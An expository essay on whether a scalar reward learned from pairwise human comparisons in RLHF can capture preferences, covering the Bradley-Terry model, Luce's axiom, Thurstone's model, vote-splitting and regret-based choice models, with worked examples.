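# Whether a scalar reward can capture human preferences

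## How human choices are turned into a reward function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Engineers use it when they can recognise what they want but cannot write it down. Nobody has a good formula for a backflip in terms of joint angles and torques, or for a helpful answer to a question, but most people can pick the better of two attempts. Engineers collect many of these choices, fit a numerical score to them, and train the system to earn a high score. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call RLHF the canonical approach to aligning large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with human values.

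Inferring a reward function from human choices requires a theory of how choices relate to rewards. The usual theory assumes that each person has a hidden numerical reward, that rewards add up over successive steps, and that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This is a strong claim about people, and one can doubt it while accepting that systems trained on it work well.

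Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step, the system receives an observation, such as the current screen of a video game, and chooses an action using a rule called a policy. A reward function gives each step a number, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total. In a video game, the reward can be the points. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), no ready-made reward function is available, so training uses a reward model, which is a reward function learned from human judgements, usually a neural network. People called annotators supply these judgements by comparing either whole responses or segments, which are short sequences of states and actions.

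### Comparing clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set the pattern that most later work follows. They trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games, but hid the real score, so human comparisons were the systems' only guide to the task.

Their method runs three processes in parallel. The policy acts, producing footage, and trains on the rewards that a reward network predicts. The software cuts segments from the footage and sends them in pairs to an annotator. The reward network trains on all the annotator's answers so far. To choose the pairs, the team fitted several reward networks (usually three) and selected the pairs on which their predictions differed most. The team described this approach as crude and reported that it worsened performance on some tasks.

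The annotator compared two clips, each one to two seconds long, and could pick either clip, call a tie, or press "can't tell". Contractors took three to five seconds per pair, so a whole task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The clip length was a compromise, because single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result, while the network learned more from each longer clip but less per frame.

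The team asked contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only by what they saw in it. Atari contractors also had to ignore how the player had got into its situation, so an extra life or a more advanced level didn't matter. The formula below is based on roughly the same idea, that people already judge a clip by what happens inside it.

For one task, in which a robot arm had to reach a red dot, contractors were told that being near the dot for a while and then far from it for a while was worse than staying at a medium distance throughout. A sum of step rewards can reproduce that rule, but only if each extra unit of distance lowers the reward by more than the previous one did. For example, if the reward is minus the squared distance, two steps at distance 1 total −2, while one step at distance 0 and one at distance 2 total −4.

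### The formula and its loss

In words, the probability that a person prefers a segment is proportional to the exponential of its hidden reward, summed over the length of the clip. In symbols, for two segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ with observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$, and with $\hat r$ for the reward network's estimate:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

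The sum inside each exponential is the segment's partial return. Suppose the first segment has three steps with rewards of 1, 1 and 1, and the second has three steps with rewards of 0, 0 and 1. Their partial returns are 3 and 1. Since $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, the predicted chance that a person picks the first segment is 20.1/22.8, or about 88%.

Totals of 103 and 101 would give the same 88%, because only the difference between the totals matters. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the top gives $1/(1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)})$, the logistic function of that difference. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. The Elo rating in chess is closely related, with the gap between two players' points giving the chance that one beats the other. In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of the gap in reward represents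 how reliably a person would choose one clip over the other. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing either clip, while a gap of 2 means an 88% chance of choosing the clip with the higher reward, and a gap of 4 means 98%.

Because only differences in reward count, the data cannot determine the zero point of the scale. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised the predicted rewards to an average of zero. This is harmless if the two clips are equally long, because adding 1 to every step's reward then raises both totals by the same amount. If the clips differ in length, the longer clip's total rises more. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) includes equal length as a condition in its set-up.

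To fit the network, the team minimised the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big( \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

Here $\mu$ is (1, 0) if the person chose the first clip and (0, 1) if they chose the second. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the model's reward totals for the two clips are 3 and 1, the loss is 0.13 when the person chose the clip with the higher total and 2.13 when they chose the other. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the sum of these losses over all comparisons. The data contain no rewards for single steps, so the network must learn step rewards whose sums account for the choices.

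A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, so $\mu$ is (½, ½). The loss is then lowest, at 0.69, when the two clips' reward totals are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they are 3 and 1, so ties pull the totals together. The team discarded "can't tell" answers, so they do not affect the reward. Contractors were supposed to give this answer if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate, and often the reason must have been mundane (in one task the pendulum kept swinging off the edge of the screen). But discarding these answers would also have removed any pair that a person understood but could not rank, and such incomparable options are a serious difficulty for the idea of a single scale of value.

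For a difference as large as 10, the plain formula predicts one contrary answer in about 22,000, but people who click every few seconds for hours slip far more often. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The 88% in the example becomes 0.9 × 88% + 5% = 84%, and every prediction stays between 5% and 95%, however large the gap. The assumption also limits how much a single slip can distort the fitted rewards. Under the plain formula, a slip on a pair with a gap of 10 adds 10 to the loss, and the network would have to change its rewards substantially to accommodate it. With the assumption, the same slip adds about 3, and no slip can add more.

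The sums in the formula give every step of the clip the same weight. Reinforcement learning more often uses discounting, which gives each step's reward slightly less weight than the one before. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues grant that leaving it out could amount to treating the person as indifferent to when things happen within the clip, and that discounting, or estimating the person's own discount function, would also have been reasonable. They did use discounting to train their policies, with a factor of 0.995 per step for the robots and 0.99 for the Atari players. An Atari clip had 25 steps, so in the policy's objective a reward at the end of a clip counts about 79% as much as the same reward at the start, while in the model of the annotator the two count equally. This mismatch is small over a clip, but in the policy's objective a reward 100 steps ahead counts only about 37%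 as much as an immediate one.

### What the experiments tested

On eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward, and human answers were usually only slightly less useful than answers generated by a program. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the policies learned a good deal on most games and beat the standard method on a driving game, but they never cleared the first level of Q*bert. Researchers also used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

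The experiments by Christiano and colleagues are good evidence that the learning method works, but weaker evidence that people's preferences have the form it assumes. They say that a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person prefers one segment to another whenever its rewards add up to more. Their program for synthetic answers met that condition by construction, since it always chose the segment with the higher true score. The contractors were given a description of the task, so they were reporting on someone else's scoring rule, which was quite simple. The backflip is closer to a real test, but the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the result by watching it.

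### From clips to chatbot answers

The same formula applies to text from language models. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the probability that the annotator prefers $y_1$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ now stands for the logistic function. The whole response usually counts as one step, so it gets a single reward and the sum over time has only one term.

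*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. The team then trained a reward model to score responses so that the difference between two scores is the log odds of one response being preferred to the other. A difference of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, or an 88% chance. Adding the same number to every score does not change the loss, so the team shifted the scores to make responses written by the annotators average zero. In each episode of policy training, the model received a prompt, wrote one response and received its score, with a penalty at each token (a word or piece of a word) for drifting away from the model's starting behaviour.

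*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which the reward model produces an output at every token but training and use still keep only the one at the last token. The preference labels now come from people, a carefully prompted language model, or both. Some labelling interfaces allow ties and others force a choice, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that almost everyone ends up training on pairs with one chosen and one rejected response.

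Some methods treat each token, rather than the whole reply, as a step with its own reward, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes. The reply's total reward is then a sum of hundreds of terms. Conversations also have several turns. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out that scoring each reply as a complete episode in effect sets the discount factor to 0, which ignores everything that happens later in the conversation.

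### Four assumptions in one equation

Raheja and Pochhi write the core assumption as a single line: there exists a reward function such that, for every prompt and every pair of responses, the probability of preferring one is the logistic function of the difference in reward. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) it is still a standard assumption of RLHF, though one that can be limiting. For clips there is the summing over time as well. Taken apart, the theory holds that:

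1. one number exists for each option, whatever mixture of things the person cares about in it;
2. the rewards of successive steps add up to that number;
3. people's errors follow the exponential rule, so that they are common when two totals are close and die away at a set rate as the totals move apart;
4. the same fixed reward lies behind every judgement, whoever makes it, whenever, and however someone puts the question.

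These assumptions can fail separately. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no single number for each option can represent those preferences, because A's number would have to be both higher and lower than C's. Someone who judges a clip by its worst moment does have one number per clip, but it isn't the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox and colleagues (2022) argue that nearly all work of this kind wrongly assumes that people judge by summed reward alone. They propose using regret instead, meaning the shortfall from the best available decisions, but keep the exponential rule. The 10% allowance of 2017 was already a small departure from that rule. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* includes a method that drops the rule entirely but keeps the hidden reward, learning from answers that follow the reward without error.

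The assumption of one fixed reward is the hardest to check from annotators' answers. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Annotators who all shared a single reward would agree at about that rate if each picked the better response in any pair with a probability of 84% (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). A group whose members never erred would agree just as often if, on each pair, 84% of them preferred one response and 16% preferred the other. If each person judges each pair once, the two groups produce the same data, and the usual fit treats both as sharing one reward and sometimes erring. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes this explicit by giving every annotator a separate reward, averaging their choice probabilities, and fitting one scalar function to the average.

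### What "capture" could mean

In the least demanding sense, a reward function captures preferences if it predicts choices. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of the same course, calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats it as a local approximation, in which the scalar stands for whatever the annotators were responding to in the pairs they saw. A reward model can meet this standard by predicting choices reasonably well, even if its scalar corresponds to no hidden quantity in anyone's head. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of annotators in their training set 72.4% of the time and those of other annotators 69.6% of the time, close to the rate at which the annotators agreed with each other.

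One could instead judge the function by whether it ranks the options correctly, which is different from whether it predicts the probability of each choice. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 put three options in the same order as scores of 30, 10 and 0, but the first set predicts that a person will choose the top option over the middle one 88% of the time, while the second predicts that they will almost always choose it. A function can therefore rank options correctly even when its probabilities are badly wrong. It can also predict choices well for the pairs that annotators saw but misplace options that nobody compared.

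In the most demanding sense, a reward function captures a person's preferences if training on it leads to a policy the person would endorse. This is the sense that matters once a system acts. Ranking the options correctly does not guarantee such a policy, because policies involve risk. Suppose a policy yields the best of three options half the time and the worst otherwise. If the options score 3, 1 and 0, the policy's expected reward is 1.5, which is higher than the reward for getting the middle option every time. If the middle option scores 2.5 instead, the ranking is the same, but getting that option every time has the higher expected reward.

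A reward model that predicts annotators' choices well does not guarantee a good policy, because during training the policy moves away from the behaviour they judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because engineers train the model to classify preferences when what they want is a good policy.

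The person judging an output may also not be the person who requested it. The people who wanted the backflip compared the clips themselves and could see whether they had got it. InstructGPT's annotators judged answers to prompts that mostly came from other people, whose intentions they had to guess from the text, and the team acknowledged that annotators could misunderstand what a user meant.

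## What the exponential choice rule assumes about human error

The Bradley-Terry model predicts how often people will pick the option with the lower reward. It therefore includes a theory of human error as well as a theory of value, and the fitted rewards depend on both. Psychologists and statisticians developed this theory of error between 1927 and 1959. Its two standard derivations rest on different claims about people.

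### Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, and Luce

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option has a fixed value for a person, who perceives it with a random error that changes from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever option seems better at the moment. This is the random utility view. Thurstone gave the errors a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For two options with values $s_1$ and $s_2$ and independent errors of spread $\sigma$, this gives

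$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model gives each option a positive number $u$ and sets the chance of choosing option 1 over option 2 at $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. Writing $u$ as $e^r$ turns this into the logistic function of $r_1 - r_2$, so the exponential is only a change of notation. The model's substantive assumption is that the odds of choosing one option over another equal the ratio of their numbers.

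Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice, and his version covers menus of any size.

### The derivation from Luce's axiom

Luce's axiom holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, write it as follows, for any two menus $S$ and $T$ that both contain $x$ and $y$:

$$\frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(y \mid S)} = \frac{P(x \mid T)}{P(y \mid T)}$$

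The IIA of their title stands for independence of irrelevant alternatives. (Voting theorists use the same name for a condition on how a group ranks options, which is the sense in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025).)

To get from the axiom to the rule, suppose that every option has at least some chance of being chosen. Take the menu $M$ of all options, pick one of them, $z$, as a yardstick, and define $v(x) = P(x \mid M)/P(z \mid M)$. The odds of $x$ over $y$ on the full menu are then $v(x)/v(y)$, and by the axiom they are the same on every smaller menu $S$ that contains both. The probabilities on $S$ must also add up to 1, and only one set of numbers has these ratios and that sum:

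$$P(x \mid S) = \frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} v(y)} = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\sum_{y \in S} e^{r(y)}}, \qquad r(x) = \log v(x)$$

With two options, the exponential choice rule is the Bradley-Terry model. The derivation assumes only Luce's choice axiom, without any assumptions about errors or hidden values, so evidence against the axiom is evidence against the rule.

### The derivation from random errors

The other derivation keeps Thurstone's model, in which each option's apparent value is its reward plus an error, but changes the shape of the error distribution. The errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which has a long tail towards high values. The chance that an error falls below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$.

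Write $\Delta$ for $r_1 - r_2$ and suppose the first option's error happens to be $t$. The first option wins if the second's error is below $t + \Delta$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-t}e^{-\Delta})$. Averaging over all values of $t$, weighted by the Gumbel density $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$, and substituting $w = e^{-t}$ gives

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\exp\left(-e^{-t}(1+e^{-\Delta})\right)dt = \int_0^\infty e^{-w(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,dw = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

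The errors can be fixed biases of different annotators rather than mistakes, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) assume in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each annotator would always give the same answer to the same pair, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets it.

This derivation assumes that the errors are independent of one another, have the same spread for every option, and follow a Gumbel distribution, though the last of these assumptions matters least.

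### Odds multiply

Both derivations make a testable prediction. If the odds of A over B are $v(A)/v(B)$ and the odds of B over C are $v(B)/v(C)$, multiplying them cancels $v(B)$ and gives the odds of A over C. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Each of these pairs has odds of 7 to 3, so the model predicts, without any data comparing A with C, that the odds of A over C are 49 to 9 and A beats C 84.5% of the time.

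Normal errors would give 85.3% instead. Detecting that difference would take several thousand comparisons of A with C, so the choice between Thurstone's curve and the logistic one hardly matters for moderate preferences. It matters more for strong ones. If both starting figures are 95%, the logistic rule predicts that C beats A once in about 360 comparisons, while Thurstone's curve predicts once in about 2,000.

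Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a Bradley-Terry model fits a set of pairwise choice probabilities if and only if the odds for every compared pair can be written as a ratio of two positive numbers, one fixed for each response. Data can meet this condition on frequencies without any hidden reward. Suppose an engineer builds a dataset by drawing every "preferred" response from one source and every "rejected" response, independently, from another. The model then fits perfectly even though the data reflect nobody's preferences, and a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second.

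### Reading strength from frequency

Fitting the rule converts how often people choose an option into how much they prefer it. Choosing one option over another 60% of the time corresponds to a reward gap of 0.4, and 99% of the time to a gap of 4.6. Policy training then treats these gaps as amounts of value and trades them off against each other.

Luce and Patrick Suppes discussed a kind of case in which this goes wrong, and Amos Tversky took it up in 1972. Someone cannot decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, and picks each half the time. Offered the Paris trip or the same trip plus one dollar, they take the dollar almost every time. But offered Paris plus a dollar or Rome, they still pick each about half the time. The rule can't accommodate this, because if they choose Paris plus a dollar over plain Paris 99% of the time, and choose Paris and Rome equally often, then under the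 rule they must also choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome 99% of the time.

The fitted preference strengths are also wrong. Suppose the same person chooses a central hotel over a suburban one 80% of the time, which the rule fits with a gap of 1.4. The dollar's gap is 4.6, so the rule values it at more than three times as much as the better hotel, even if the person would on average pay fifty dollars for the upgrade. The person chooses the dollar so reliably because it has no drawback, but choice frequency alone doesn't distinguish this from the dollar being worth a lot.

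In random-utility terms, the independence assumption has failed. Whatever makes Paris attractive today, such as a film the person saw last night, makes Paris plus a dollar attractive to the same degree, so the two errors cancel in the comparison. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, put this into Thurstone's formula by giving the two errors a correlation $\rho$:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

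As $\rho$ approaches 1, the denominator shrinks towards zero, and a tiny difference in value settles the choice.

Pukdee and colleagues show that when no set of scores matches the data, fitting returns the closest Bradley-Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If annotators compare the three trips equally often, the best scores are 0.74 for Paris plus a dollar, 0 for Rome and −0.74 for Paris. The fitted model predicts that Paris plus a dollar beats plain Paris only 81% of the time, and that Rome beats Paris 68% of the time and loses to Paris plus a dollar equally often. All three predictions are wrong, and the two involving Rome show preferences that do not exist. If annotators compare one pair more often than the others,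 the fitted scores change even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Bakshi and colleagues looked for a milder version of the same effect in about 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Two models from the same family are similar options, like Paris with and without the dollar. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%. Across all pairs, the log-odds between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as Bradley-Terry scores predicted (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), enough to turn a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. The factor was 1.26 for two sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab.

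In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the effects pointed the same way, though with wide intervals. The figure for versions also depends on how the analysis treats ties, and falls to 1.21 when it keeps all of them. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The result also doesn't transfer directly to RLHF, because the Arena gives each model one score across all prompts, while a reward model scores one response to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues offer the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis. It is plausible because reward models often train on pairs of responses sampled from a single policy, and such responses are close to being copies of each other.

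### The red bus and the blue bus

Near-copies cause a different problem when there are more than two options. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers retold with buses. A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. Then a blue bus becomes available that differs only in its paint. The axiom requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay even, and the two buses are equally likely, so the chance of driving falls from a half to a third. A more sensible prediction is that the commuter still drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time.

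Xu and colleagues used this example to criticize RLHF. Suppose 60% of people want one kind of message and 40% want another, and everyone is indifferent between messages of the same kind. Annotators choose among two messages of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits evenly between the two popular messages, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. To match these shares, the reward model must score the unpopular message higher than each popular one, by log(4/3) or about 0.29. If annotators instead choose between one message of each kind, the same people produce shares of 60% and 40%, and the reward model scores the popular message higher.

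The error is worse when the starting model is already good. In the simulations, 80% of the starting model's messages were of the popular kind, so menus more often contained several of them, which split the vote. With four messages per menu, the formula implies that training favours the unpopular kind unless the majority exceeds about 66%.

They also tested a real reward model, using responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred response in about 70% of test cases. One trained on menus with one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses did worse than chance. As in the bus example, the three GPT-4 responses split 70% of the choices, so each got about 23%, less than the 30% that went to the single GPT-3.5 response.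 The results come from one prompt and simulated annotators, but the vote-splitting that produced them is not specific to this experiment.

Standard RLHF mostly avoids this problem because it trains on pairs. Even InstructGPT split its longer rankings into pairs for training. Someone who likes the popular kind of message ranks both copies above the third, and each pair records that preference in full. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the standard method and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, fail only with three or more options. They warn instead about changes to the standard method. One variant, inclusive learning, uses the language model's own log-probabilities as rewards and aims to reproduce the spread of opinion. It fails even on pairs. In their worked example, there are 10 ways to phrase the message that 60%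 of people want and 100 ways to phrase the other. The policy produces the majority's message only 13% of the time, because each phrasing counts as a separate option.

### Near-certain preferences

The logistic function approaches 1 but never reaches it. If everyone prefers one response to another, no finite gap in reward matches the data, and a larger gap always fits slightly better. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced what this does to the policy. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, here called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and with $\tau$ for the strength of that penalty, the best policy is

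$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

If the gap is infinite, the policy never produces the losing response, however large $\tau$ is, so the penalty no longer keeps the policy near its starting point.

A few annotators often agree unanimously even though people in general rarely do. If 80% of people prefer a response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. Sun and colleagues point out that in typical preference data each response appears in only one comparison, so every observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise criticizes the usual loss for setting the target probability at 1 for every label, including labels where the annotator barely preferred the winner. Christiano and colleagues allow for a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, but this doesn't remove the problem, since the predicted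 probability reaches its ceiling of 95% only at an infinite reward gap.

In practice the scores stay finite. A network uses the same weights for all responses, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gaps between scores, and engineers also regularise the network or stop training early. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting of the reward model is crucial to RLHF's success, and that DPO loses the benefit because it has no reward model to underfit. If they are right, the size of a large fitted gap reflects the training procedure at least as much as anyone's preferences. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) limits the gap explicitly, with a penalty that grows as the predicted probability nears 1, so that the optimal gap is finite.

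Near-certainty also makes predictions about other pairs fragile. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example with three options. In the data, A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 2% of the time. Two reward models learn the second figure exactly but miss the first by about one percentage point, in opposite directions. Because odds multiply, their predictions for A against C are far apart:

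| | A beats B | B beats C | Implied: A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| First model | 0.9999 | 0.02 | 0.995 |
| Second model | 0.9801 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

(The paper prints 0.96 for the first model, but its formula gives 0.995.) This happens because 0.9999 and 0.9801 are close as probabilities but far apart as odds, at 9,999 to 1 and about 49 to 1. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the sensitivity has no upper limit and that it affects every smooth model based on score differences, including Thurstone's. Their result is mathematical and doesn't measure how often this affects deployed reward models. But a model trained without any comparisons of A with C can only predict that preference through such chains of inference.

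### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues reply to much of this by arguing that a reward model is meant to identify good responses, so it only needs to put them in the right order, and any increasing transformation of the true reward is enough. They call this requirement order consistency and show that it is satisfied both by Bradley-Terry training and by training an ordinary classifier to predict which responses win. On this view, it hardly matters whether human errors follow a Gumbel distribution. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental runs with six language models and report that the classifiers are an effective alternative.

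The reply works for best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It is weaker for policy training. Suppose the reference model produces three responses equally often, their scores are 3, 1 and 0, and the penalty strength is 1. By the formula, the best policy produces them 84%, 11% and 4% of the time. Raising the middle score to 2.5 keeps the order the same but changes the shares to 60%, 37% and 3%. If every score is multiplied by the same factor, engineers can adjust $\tau$ to compensate, but no single $\tau$ can compensate when the gaps between scores change by different factors.

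Magnitudes also matter across prompts, since the same penalty usually applies to all of them. Annotators without medical training may choose almost at random between a correct dose and a dangerous one, which gives a reward gap near zero, but agree almost unanimously that an answer without typos is better, which gives a large gap. Even if both gaps have the right sign, training will push harder for correct spelling than for correct doses. When rewards add up over time, an increasing transformation of each step's reward can even reverse the order of the totals. For example, step rewards of 2 and 2 have a higher total than 0 and 3 (4 versus 3), but a lower total once each reward is squared (8 versus 9).

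Order consistency also assumes that the order is reliable. In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, a slightly larger error in the second model would have put C ahead of A.

### Response times and distributions of scores

If choice frequencies are a poor guide to strength, other evidence might help. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, and software can record the time of every answer at no extra cost to the annotator. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, built this into a model of choices between mobile phone contracts. The choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule, and in one version the response time follows an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda$, where

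$$\log \lambda = c_1\,|U(a) - U(b)| + c_2$$

Here $U$ is the value of a contract, $c_2$ captures how fast the person generally works, and $c_1$ captures how much a larger gap speeds them up. If $c_1$ is 2, a pair with a gap of 0.5 takes on average 37% as long as a pair with no gap. The team tested the model on 30 people in a laboratory, using an eye tracker to record which features they looked at. It reports that including response times and attention in the model brought the fitted preferences closer to the participants' actual ones.

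This could help when each pair gets only one judgement, since quick and slow answers would count differently. But it wouldn't solve the Paris problem. People take the extra dollar at once because the comparison is easy, and a model like this would assign the dollar a high value. Jiang and colleagues describe response time as a proxy for cognitive effort and for how easily people can tell the options apart, which choice frequency already tracks. With chatbot responses, the time would also depend on how long the texts are.

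Another approach replaces the single score with a distribution. Jiang and colleagues treat the whole value function as uncertain and narrow it down as data arrive. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead gives each response its own probability distribution over a finite set of ratings. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every distribution is a Gumbel of the same shape. In the paper's model, the spread can vary, and a response that divides annotators can have one peak at a high rating and another at a low one.

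The best version averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, against 68.6 for a Bradley-Terry reward model of similar size. These are the developers' own figures. The systems also differ in more than their choice rule, so the gain may have other causes.

Distributions of this kind can represent the three trips, but they fail when a fourth, Rome plus a dollar, is added. For the first three, let Paris always score 5, Paris plus a dollar always score 6, and Rome score 0 or 10 with equal chance. Paris plus a dollar then always beats Paris, and Rome beats each of them half the time. The fourth trip must always beat Rome and leave the person torn between it and either Paris trip. If scores are drawn independently and Paris plus a dollar always outscores Paris, some cutoff must separate their possible scores. Another cutoff must separate the possible scores of the two Rome trips. If the Paris cutoff is lower,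 every possible score for Paris is below every possible score for Rome plus a dollar, so Rome plus a dollar always wins, even though the person is torn between the two. If the Rome cutoff is lower, Paris plus a dollar always beats Rome, though the person is torn between those two as well.

The remedy is to allow the errors of similar options to be correlated, as one version of Thurstone's formula does. But Bakshi and colleagues note that pairwise choices alone are not enough to determine the full pattern of correlations, so they also had to use outside information about which models came from the same family and how similarly their answers were worded.

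## Whether people judge behaviour by the sum of its rewards

The exponential choice rule works with any score. Christiano and colleagues used a clip's partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside it. But a person watching a clip can also see the position the player ends in, and may prefer the clip with the better prospects even if nothing good has happened in it yet.

### Three scores for one clip

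Two alternatives to partial return take prospects into account. Both use the value of a state, $V^*(s)$, which is the total reward a system can expect from that state onwards if it always acts in the best way. A related quantity, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected total if the system takes action $a$ now and acts in the best way afterwards. The gap between the two is what action $a$ costs compared with the best action. For a segment of $n$ steps that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_n$, the three scores are

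$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

$$\text{change in expected return} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$$

In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed regret as a model of human choice. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats change in expected return as a separate model. Under the exponential rule, a person tends to choose the clip with the higher partial return, the lower regret or the greater change in expected return, depending on the model.

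In the 2022 paper's main example, a vehicle moves on a grid where every step has a reward of −1 until it reaches its goal. Two clips show two steps each, so both have a partial return of −2, and the usual model predicts that people will split evenly between them. In one clip the vehicle takes the shortest route towards the goal. Its regret is 0 because both steps are the best available. In the other clip the vehicle moves away from the goal. Each step adds 2 to the regret, one for the step itself and one for coming back, for a total of 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

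In another of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet. A different problem arises when a clip shows someone buying a lottery ticket and winning. Its partial return is high even if buying tickets is a bad idea.

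The table gives all three scores for these cases. The grid's numbers follow from the example, and the rest are made up: a scrape has a reward of −1, a crash has a reward of −100, and a ticket costs 2 and has a one in a thousand chance of paying 1,000.

| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | 4 | −4 |
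| Car about to hit the wall | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −1 | 0 | 0 |
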